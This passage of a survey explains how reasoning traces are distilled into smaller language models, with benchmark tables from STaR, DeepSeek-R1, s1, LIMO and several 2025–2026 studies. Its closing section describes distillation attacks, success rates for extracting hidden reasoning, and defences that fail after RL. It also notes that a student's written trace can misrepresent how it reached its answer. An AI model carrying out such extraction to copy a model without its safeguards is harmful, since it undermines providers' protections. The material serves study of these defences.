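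After 16 rounds, the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5% with hints and 68.8% without them, compared with 60.0% after training on answers alone. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 10.7%, and the hints hardly helped. The loop needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition.

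### Explanations from a larger model

STaR trains a model on explanations it wrote itself. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, instead trained T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters on explanations from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They wanted small, cheap models for single tasks. With a few examples in its prompt, PaLM wrote an answer and a short explanation for every training question. One question is how much more carpet Jesse needs for a room of 11 by 15 feet if she already has 16 square feet, and the explanation includes the formula for area, length times width.

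The student learned two tasks. After one prefix it had to give the answer, and after another the explanation. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanations. In use, the student receives only the answer prefix, so it writes no explanation and costs no more to run than an ordinary classifier. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest student on two tests of inference, CommonsenseQA and a set of arithmetic word problems.

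| Training | e-SNLI (inference) | ANLI (harder inference) | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Explanation and answer as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Explanation and answer as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The gain is large on ANLI and modest elsewhere. Training with explanations also required less data. On e-SNLI, training with explanations on an eighth of the examples worked better than training without them on the full set, though the saving was only about a quarter on CommonsenseQA and a fifth on SVAMP. On ANLI, a student with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM itself after training on 80% of the data, which is less surprising given that PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt.

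Writing the explanation before the answer, as later reasoning models do, brought almost no improvement, probably because a student this small often writes a wrong explanation and then bases its answer on it. In Hsieh and colleagues' method, the explanations improve what the student learns from each example, but the student doesn't reason its way to an answer after training.

### Many solutions to one problem

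Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, studied a single round of fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K with their human-written solutions. Each model then wrote 100 solutions for each problem. A program removed solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation and kept one for each distinct list of equations. The researchers added the kept solutions to the human-written ones and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set.

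The last column gives the results when all five models' solutions were pooled.

| Base model | Human solutions only | With its own solutions | Distinct solutions per problem | With all five models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 35.9 | 41.7 | 5.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 41.6 | 47.5 | 5.2 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 43.0 | 49.1 | 5.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 50.0 | 54.8 | 5.3 | 55.3 |
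| LLaMA, 33 billion | 54.6 | 54.5 | 2.8 | 57.9 |

The gain depended on the number of different solutions. The smallest model generated about 53 correct solutions per problem, but only about five used different equations, and training on all the correct solutions worked no better than training on just the distinct ones. The 33-billion-parameter model solved the training problems even more often, 89% of the time, but it had largely memorised the human solutions and seldom produced a different one. Training on its own output did not improve it, while training on the pool improved it by about three points.

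Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature similar to the one that had hurt results in STaR. This probably did no harm here because their models had already trained on human solutions, because a numerical answer is much harder to guess than one of five options, and because the program also checked the arithmetic. They found that better base models gained less from extra short solutions to school mathematics problems. Pooled solutions from the four smaller models did not improve the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that better pretraining was the most important way forward.

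### What a long trace contains

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. Such models write at length before they answer, and the text differs from a worked solution in kind as well as length. Take an invented problem, in which a rectangle has a perimeter of 40 and an area of 91 and the task is to find its diagonal. A worked solution would be that the sides add up to 20 and multiply to 91, so they are 7 and 13, and the diagonal is √218, or about 14.8. A reasoning trace might look like this:

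> The sides add up to 40 and multiply to 91, so they solve x² − 40x + 91 = 0. The discriminant is 1,600 − 364 = 1,236, which isn't a square. That's odd for a problem like this. Wait, the perimeter counts each side twice, so the sides add up to 20. Then x² − 20x + 91 = 0, the discriminant is 400 − 364 = 36, and the sides are 13 and 7. This checks out, since 13 × 7 = 91 and 2 × (13 + 7) = 40. The diagonal is √(169 + 49) = √218, about 14.8. That's longer than the longer side and shorter than the two sides together, as it should be.

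A short worked solution contains only the steps that succeeded. A student model trained on such solutions gets no examples of recovering from a mistake, which is the weakness of teacher forcing on long answers. Training on long reasoning traces gives the student practice in noticing that something is odd, going back and checking the result, but it also trains the student on the mistakes.

The first open reasoning models acquired these habits without people writing them in. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model by RL alone, rewarding right answers and a fixed format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek argued that human-written solutions are poor material for teaching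 these habits because they usually leave out reflection and verification.

The conversational tone of R1's traces, on the other hand, was a design choice. R1-Zero's traces mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of them in a natural first-person style. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek warned that the lively style reflects its own engineering and might lead users to trust the model too much. Student models trained on R1's traces pick up this style along with the reasoning.

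### The distilled DeepSeek models

DeepSeek produced its 800,000 training examples late in the work on R1. An intermediate model, already trained by RL, wrote several attempts at each problem, and the developers kept only the correct ones. Where a simple rule couldn't judge an answer, another DeepSeek model compared it with the reference answer. The developers also removed traces with mixed languages, very long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.

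The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens and the programming examples 7,436. The collection totals about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 17 times as many as FLAN processed during fine-tuning. The table compares the students with R1, with GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, and with a student-sized model that DeepSeek trained by RL instead. MATH-500 contains competition problems of mixed difficulty, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems.

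| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
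| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student, which started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, beat GPT-4o at mathematics by a wide margin but lost to it just as clearly at science and programming. The largest student did best on the science questions, although it scored slightly lower on AIME than a model half its size. This suggests that the students mainly learned a way of working from the traces, and could use it only where pretraining had given them the necessary knowledge.

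For the RL comparison, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled model on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that small models do better by learning from a stronger model than through their own large-scale RL, which would also take enormous computing power. The evidence supports this for anyone who can get the traces, but someone must first train the stronger model and generate them. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the dataset, including 5,000 for the dataset. The experiment treats the two methods as alternatives, although a distilled model can also be trained further with RL. DeepSeek expected this to help considerably but left it to others to explore.

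While building R1, DeepSeek also fine-tuned its own large base model on the same 800,000 examples. This model scored 78.1% on AIME, above the 74.0% of the intermediate model that had generated the reasoning traces. Keeping only correct attempts may explain the improvement, as it does in STaR, so a model trained by imitation can exceed its teacher's average performance.

### A thousand examples or fewer

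Within weeks, two groups reported strong results with about a thousandth of this data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics with some science, law and logic, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They then cut the collection down to 1,000:

- They removed questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581, and took 384 directly from sources they considered especially good.
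- They removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
- They sorted these by subject, repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, with a preference for longer traces. The final set covers 50 subjects.

Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. A change to how the model was run raised the score to 56.7%. When the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced the marker with the word "Wait", which often made the model recheck its work. This stopped helping after about six repetitions. The original model did not match the fine-tuned model even when it answered each problem up to 64 times and the most common answer was used.

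The selection of the 1,000 examples mattered. Training on a random 1,000, the 1,000 longest traces or the 1,000 most varied examples gave results around 30% worse on AIME on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen set. The correctness of the answers apparently mattered much less. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers as correct, and kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

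*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH with only 817 training examples. According to *Stop Overthinking* (2025), the questions were chosen for difficulty, generality and range of knowledge, and the solutions for clear structure, helpful intermediate steps and careful verification. LIMO's "less is more" hypothesis is that a few examples can bring out sophisticated reasoning if the model learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining and the examples demonstrate well how to use it. This extends LIMA's argument about style to problem-solving. The evidence is better than LIMA's because a program can check the answers to competition problems, so scores depend little on a judge's taste, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guesses are rarely correct.

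### A million examples

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *OpenThoughts*, building a public dataset whose third version has 1.2 million examples. They changed one construction step at a time, trained a student model on each resulting dataset and compared the scores.

Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. Selecting questions that a language model rated as difficult, or that drew long answers, worked better than the kinds of filters developers use on pretraining text. Collecting up to 16 answers to the same question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset without new questions. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that different solutions to one problem are useful.

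Filtering the answers brought no clear benefit. Filtering was essential in STaR because most of GPT-J's attempts at GSM8K were wrong, and the known answers were the only way to tell good solutions from bad. A strong reasoning model, by contrast, writes mostly sensible traces even when its final answer is wrong. Discarding its failures also removes many of the hardest questions, which may be the most useful ones.

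QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, was the best teacher. Students trained on its traces did better than those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored higher on some of the same benchmarks. A model's test scores are evidently not enough to predict how much a student can learn from its text.

### Why both sizes can work

The results are easiest to compare for models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) report another such result in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*. They trained on a later version of the thousand s1 examples, in which traces from DeepSeek-R1 replaced those from Gemini (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*).

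| Training | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, traces from Gemini | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 64.4 | 94.1 | 62.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | – |
| Bespoke, traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

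These scores are from 2025 and are a poor guide to what models can do now. They are also imprecise, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. The groups tested their models in different ways, and DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen2.5 while the others started from the instruction-tuned version. Even so, some patterns in the scores are too large to be noise.

The base model had already learned most of what it needed, since it solved 84% of MATH-500 and a quarter of AIME before training on any long traces. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets s1's success as a sign that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. Results from Hwang and colleagues also suggest this. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on the 1,000 s1 examples and on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts, the average over the three tests was 63.9 with the small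 set and 65.8 with the large one.

Calling this ability "latent" may be too convenient, however, because recent base models have probably seen many reasoning traces in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that its own base model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, which exposed it to a significant amount of reasoning. If so, the model had already learned part of what the million examples teach before it was fine-tuned on a thousand. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek also ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released before o1. It scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So a model can develop some of this ability without traces from earlier reasoning models, but DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which started from a newer Qwen model, scored much higher, at 55.5%.

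Training examples are more useful when the problems are difficult. If the student can already solve a problem in five lines, a long trace only adds length. DeepSeek-R1 uses under 100 tokens for a sum like 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 for the hardest competition problems, and the long traces contain many of the failures and recoveries that the student is supposed to learn from. Muennighoff and colleagues filtered out the problems that their student could already solve. Difficulty alone isn't enough, since the thousand longest traces made a poor training set.

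How much data is worthwhile also depends on the goal. A thousand good examples worked as well as 800,000 on MATH-500, but on AIME DeepSeek's model scored eight points higher than the best model trained on a small set. Large collections also cover more subjects. DeepSeek's included 211,000 programming examples, while s1 was mostly mathematics. How far such training carries over to other subjects is a separate question. Small student models may also need more examples because they learned less in pretraining, and later work found that some are too small to benefit from long traces at all.

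The teacher can matter more than the number of examples. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's for the same questions raised the AIME score by about 14 points, a larger gain than Bespoke's 17,000 examples could provide. R1's answers were correct somewhat more often (63.0% of the time), but OpenThoughts' filtering results make it unlikely that accuracy was the main reason for the gain.

### Traces in current training pipelines

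Developers now mostly use reasoning traces to prepare a model for RL. Hwang and colleagues describe SFT as a stage that typically comes before RL or alternates with it, and Yu and colleagues call SFT on long traces a crucial foundation for reasoning models. The reason is visible in the RL method that DeepSeek used. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

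$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the right ones get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58, so training makes the right ones more probable. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. SFT on traces beforehand, which developers call a cold start, helps the model get some attempts right so that this training has successes to reinforce.

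A cold start can also do harm if SFT makes the model too sure of one way to proceed. Its 16 attempts will then be nearly the same, which leaves little variation for RL to learn from. Yu and colleagues report that recent methods therefore change the SFT loss when RL will follow. Some put more weight on tokens where the model is uncertain. Others raise the probability of the example's token but keep the relative probabilities of the alternatives unchanged, so that different approaches stay possible.

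R1 went through SFT and RL twice. After the first round of SFT, on a few thousand cold-start examples, it followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% to R1-Zero's 46.6% on a test of prescribed formats, but it scored only 59.0% on AIME, where R1-Zero scored 77.9%. The first round of RL raised its AIME score to 74.0%. SFT on the 800,000 examples and a second round of RL then produced the final model, which scored 83.3% on the format test and 79.8% on AIME.

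Many pipelines also mix reasoning traces with ordinary short answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes how the Korean company LG trained EXAONE 4.0 on both together, so that one model can either chat or reason at length. LG also used RL, and a further stage rewarded correct, brief answers in a consistent language.

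## Which parts of a reasoning trace the student needs, 2025 to 2026

Nearly half the answers in the s1 training set were wrong, and OpenThoughts gained no clear benefit from filtering out wrong answers. A student seems to learn something from a trace besides how to solve the problem in it. To find out what, researchers damaged traces in controlled ways, trained a student on each version and compared the test scores. Others changed the length of the traces or the model that wrote them. The results also matter to a commercial and political dispute, because some AI companies now hide their models' reasoning to stop competitors from training on it.

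### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, solved mathematics problems correctly. They made altered copies of this set and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each copy.

In some copies, the researchers corrupted the content by replacing digits with random ones or removing sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". They also trained on an equal number of QwQ's traces that ended in wrong answers. In other copies, they corrupted the structure by shuffling, deleting or inserting steps, after a second model had split each trace at every backtrack, self-check or change of approach. They left the written-up solution after the trace unchanged. The last column of the table is the average over four mathematics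 tests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7 | 84.8 | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 40.0 | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 30.0 | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits random | 36.7 | 87.6 | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits random | 30.0 | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| All reasoning words removed | 33.3 | 86.6 | 63.0 |
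| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 26.7 | 82.0 | 57.2 |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 26.7 | 84.2 | 53.5 |
| All steps deleted, solution kept | 13.3 | 79.2 | 49.5 |

Most errors in the content of the traces lowered scores by two to four points on average, while shuffling two thirds of the steps removed nearly all of the gain from training. Deleting steps left the student worse than before training. When two thirds of the steps were missing from the traces, the student used 45 times as many reasoning words as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but it solved no more problems. Removing all such words from intact traces did little harm, so they appear to be neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain.

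Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The second claim is too strong. If random digits replace 70% of the originals, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learned these probabilities exactly would still give the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and the student can't learn any arithmetic from them, which probably explains the sudden collapse in the table. The experiment shows that a student can average out random errors, but a consistent error, such as never halving the perimeter, might do much more damage.

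### Copying the style

A prompt can make GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write like one. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) analysed 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model. They found that the traces moved between restating the problem, exploring approaches, checking results and combining them, often with a phrase such as "Wait" or "What if" between steps. They then prompted GPT-4o to do the same and to return to earlier steps as often as necessary.

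GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then each had up to five attempts at each question, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They matched the sizes of the two sets at about 18,000 examples per teacher. They also made a version of GPT-4o's set in which GPT-4o-mini changed the traces to end in a wrong answer, and a version of R1's set without traces. The first three columns of results are for MATH-500 and the last is for AIME 2024.

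| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ministral, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Qwen2.5 on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 | 16.7 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o's imitation traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 46.7 |
| Imitation traces with wrong endings | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 | 26.7 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 | 20.0 |

GPT-4o's imitation traces worked nearly as well as R1's. With the same prompt, GPT-4o solved only 16.7% of the AIME problems, thirty percentage points less than the Qwen model trained on its traces, so Qwen can hardly have got that ability from GPT-4o. The traces more likely trained Qwen to spend longer on a problem and use what it already knew, which fits the small-data results from s1 and LIMO.

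The word "style" understates what the students copied. Lippmann and Yang point out that even the traces with wrong final answers contain correct reasoning up to that point, and they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. GPT-4o's traces include real checks and changes of approach as well as the phrases that introduce them. Li and colleagues could remove the phrases without much loss, so the checks and changes are probably the useful part.

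Wrong endings lowered the Qwen student's AIME score by 20 points, compared with 10 in the other study (a difference of only three problems). This may be because QwQ's failed attempts lead naturally to their wrong answers, while GPT-4o-mini attached a wrong ending to sound reasoning.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Because nobody can automatically check every step of a long mathematics trace, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, chose simpler questions, for which a program can write the trace and check each part. In one example, a passage lists Morus Hasratyan's employers, with dates. The question is who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from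 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, the researchers picked a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer.

They trained small models on both kinds of trace and on answers alone. The questions about dates come from CoTemp QA, the search questions from Microsoft's MARCO, and the questions about very short stories from Facebook's bAbI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

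| Student and questions | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, dates | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, dates | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, dates | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, search | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, search | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
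| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces gave the better score in four of the seven rows, including the only one with a larger student, and incorrect traces did in the other three. The results support the paper's claim that correct traces don't reliably produce better answers, but they don't show that correctness makes no difference. In five rows, the student did better with no traces than with correct ones, so written reasoning is hardly necessary for many of these questions.

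More strikingly, the students could write a wrong trace themselves and still answer correctly. After training on incorrect traces, the smaller Llama cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then immediately gave the right answer about Hasratyan. On the story questions, Bhambri and colleagues report a right answer after a wrong trace for 72% of the test set and after a right trace for only 23%.

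They also tested students trained on incorrect traces and found no significant link between right traces and right answers. They take this as proof that the two are independent, but a test can miss a link that exists, and the training had taught these students to write wrong traces before right answers. In related work from the same group, models trained from scratch to solve mazes kept most of their accuracy when the researchers swapped traces between mazes in the training data.

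### Reading a student's reasoning

The loss allows this mismatch. For a question $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $y$, it splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

The first part is small if the student writes text like the teacher's trace, and the second is small if the student gives the right answer when given the trace. Neither part requires the answer to follow from the trace. If the question alone is enough to predict the answer, training can make both parts small without the student using the trace.

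Traces matter more for problems that a model can't solve without intermediate steps. In Lippmann and Yang's experiment, training on R1's traces raised the Qwen student's AIME score to 53.3%, compared with 20.0% for training on answers alone. Some of the text in these traces must help produce the answer, but a trace can still include steps that don't contribute to the answer or omit steps that do.

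A distilled student's trace is an unreliable account of how it reached its answer. The student has learned that reasoning text comes before answers, and it will write "let me double-check" partly because the teacher did. Even a sensible trace isn't strong evidence that the answer is right, so the answer itself should be checked when correctness matters. A trace may still contain useful warnings, such as an agent's statement that it is about to delete a file.

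Readability and usefulness for training can also conflict. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate four types of trace, with 25 people per type. The rule-written correct traces scored about 4.9 out of 5 for helping people understand the model's conclusion, and R1's scored 3.3. But training on R1's traces gave three of the four student models tested their highest accuracy on the questions about dates. The researchers suggest generating separate explanations for users, which would be easier to read but less directly connected to the process that produced the answer.

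### Bad steps still do harm

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the share of failed steps in a trace was a better predictor of whether the model would answer correctly than the trace's length or the amount of reviewing. Removing the failed steps also made the model's later reasoning more accurate.

Some developers therefore choose each step separately. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026), several teachers propose a next step and the method picks one, so a single trace can combine steps from different teachers. These traces reached the right answer more often than traces from two other methods of distilling from the same teachers, especially when the teachers had different styles. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which a generally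 stronger teacher proposes a less valid next step than the student would have.

These findings can be reconciled with the altered-trace studies. The work on failed steps concerns text in a model's context while it reasons, where a mistake can mislead everything that follows. In training, a student can learn from a mistake if the trace later corrects it. When Li and colleagues deleted all the steps and left only a clean solution, the student got worse, and they concluded that it needs examples of failed approaches and how to recover from them. The best training trace probably has some mistakes with good corrections, and few pointless steps. Similarly, for agent sessions, masking harmful steps worked slightly better than either training on them or discarding the whole session.

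### Shorter traces

Training on long traces takes a lot of compute, and students that learn from them write long answers. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested whether another model could shorten the traces before training. Two reasoning models, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters and gpt-oss with 120 billion, each wrote about 283,000 traces with correct answers. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Ministral 3 with 14 billion then rewrote the traces, keeping the essential steps and insights. The rewritten traces were 9% to 21% as long as the originals.

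The table shows the accuracy of three students on a mix of mathematics, science, medical and general questions. The students were trained with Qwen3.5 as the teacher, using LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
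| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Every student was most accurate when trained on full traces. This held for both teachers and when all the weights were trained. But training on shortened traces was 2 to 7.6 times as fast, and the students' reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter. For a company that answers millions of easy questions, that might be worth losing three points of accuracy.

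Griot and colleagues also truncated the full traces to the length of Ministral's rewrites. For Llama and for the smallest Qwen under LoRA, this was clearly worse than rewriting, but for the larger students it was about as good as Ministral's rewriting. Rewriting usually preserves more of what is useful to the student than keeping only the beginning of a trace. Training loss was a poor guide to accuracy, because the truncated traces often gave a lower loss but a less accurate student.

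The comparison isn't entirely even, because each student made one pass through its data, so those with full traces trained on several times as many tokens. On the other hand, the tests' limit of 8,192 tokens per answer cut off up to 15% of the answers from students trained on full traces, which probably lowered their scores. The tests also contained no problems as hard as AIME's. Long traces matter most for such problems, so shortening them might lower scores more there.

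A concise teacher can lower a student's score, just as a shortened trace can. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The teachers were about equally accurate, at 58.98% and 58.92%, but the brief teacher's student scored 56.9% and the other student 59.0%. The likely reason is that a strong model can safely skip a step that a weaker one needs to write out. The method combines RL with the teacher's token preferences, so SFT might behave differently, but the same reason applies to both.

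### Small students and strong teachers

Stronger teachers often produce better students. Li and colleagues' student scored 56.7% on AIME after training on about 17,000 traces from R1, and 33.3% after training on about as many from the weaker QwQ-32B-Preview. But this pattern does not hold when the teacher and student are too different. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) pairs many teachers with many students. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did, as OpenThoughts had also found for R1. R1's traces often helped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen only a little, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model was too weak to teach a 14-billion-parameter model. Traces from gpt-oss, which reasons differently from Qwen, often worked poorly. Neither size nor model family gave a simple rule for choosing a teacher.

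*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) focuses on the smallest students. It compares long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. It also compares large ordinary teachers with small ones, such as a 72-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one. The students ranged from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Those with up to about 3 billion didn't consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers and often did better with shorter, simpler solutions. Mixing long and short examples worked better for them than using long ones alone.

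A small model makes more mistakes per step than a large one, and a longer trace gives it more chances to make them. If a student has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it gets through 10 steps 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. Longer reasoning helps only if the student detects and corrects enough of its mistakes, which is harder for a small model. *MI-Distillation* (2026) suggests that small students also find the rich patterns in long traces harder to imitate.

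Some results conflict with this. Lippmann and Yang's 3-billion-parameter Llama gained 32 points on MATH-500 from R1's traces, and even the 0.8-billion-parameter student in *Compress-Distill* did best with full traces. Neither study compared long traces with short solutions written by an ordinary model, so short solutions might have worked better. The *Compress-Distill* students also had far more examples, many of them easy. The teacher's traces for simple arithmetic averaged 1,750 characters, about a tenth as long as its traces for graduate-level science. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which small students got much worse after training on even a small number of long traces, so the amount of data may partly explain the difference.

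The French company Mistral reported in 2026 that ordinary SFT on reasoning traces made the 3-billion-parameter model in its Ministral 3 family of small models extremely wordy and prone to endless repetition. Training it to match a larger reasoning model's token probabilities as well, a return to soft targets, reduced the problem. Another remedy is to blend the weights of an ordinary assistant with those of a reasoning model and use the result as the teacher. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, students of such teachers usually do best with an intermediate blend.

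### Why providers hide reasoning

Many providers of reasoning models show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents this partly as a safety measure. The company trained students on programming and defensive security tasks, giving some the exact traces and others high-level summaries. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students with exact traces did better after SFT and a small amount of RL, but gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

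The altered-trace studies would predict this direction, because a summary contains the main ideas but leaves out most of the wrong turns and corrections, much like a trace with its steps deleted. OpenAI is concerned that outsiders could use exact traces to copy abilities that help with cyberattacks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, adds that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Hiding traces also protects the companies' business, so the safety argument deserves some caution.

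O'Shei argues that users are charged for reasoning they can't see, and that they need to see it to notice when an agent is going astray. The results on mismatched traces and answers weaken this argument only somewhat, because a trace that explains an answer poorly can still give the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

It is uncertain how much protection hiding reasoning traces provides. OpenAI reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective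 right after distillation fail once the student goes through RL, and that approximate traces can then be as useful as the full hidden ones. OpenAI's students also had some RL and still did better with the exact traces, so how much hiding helps may depend on the task, the quality of the approximation or the amount of RL.

### Antidistillation sampling

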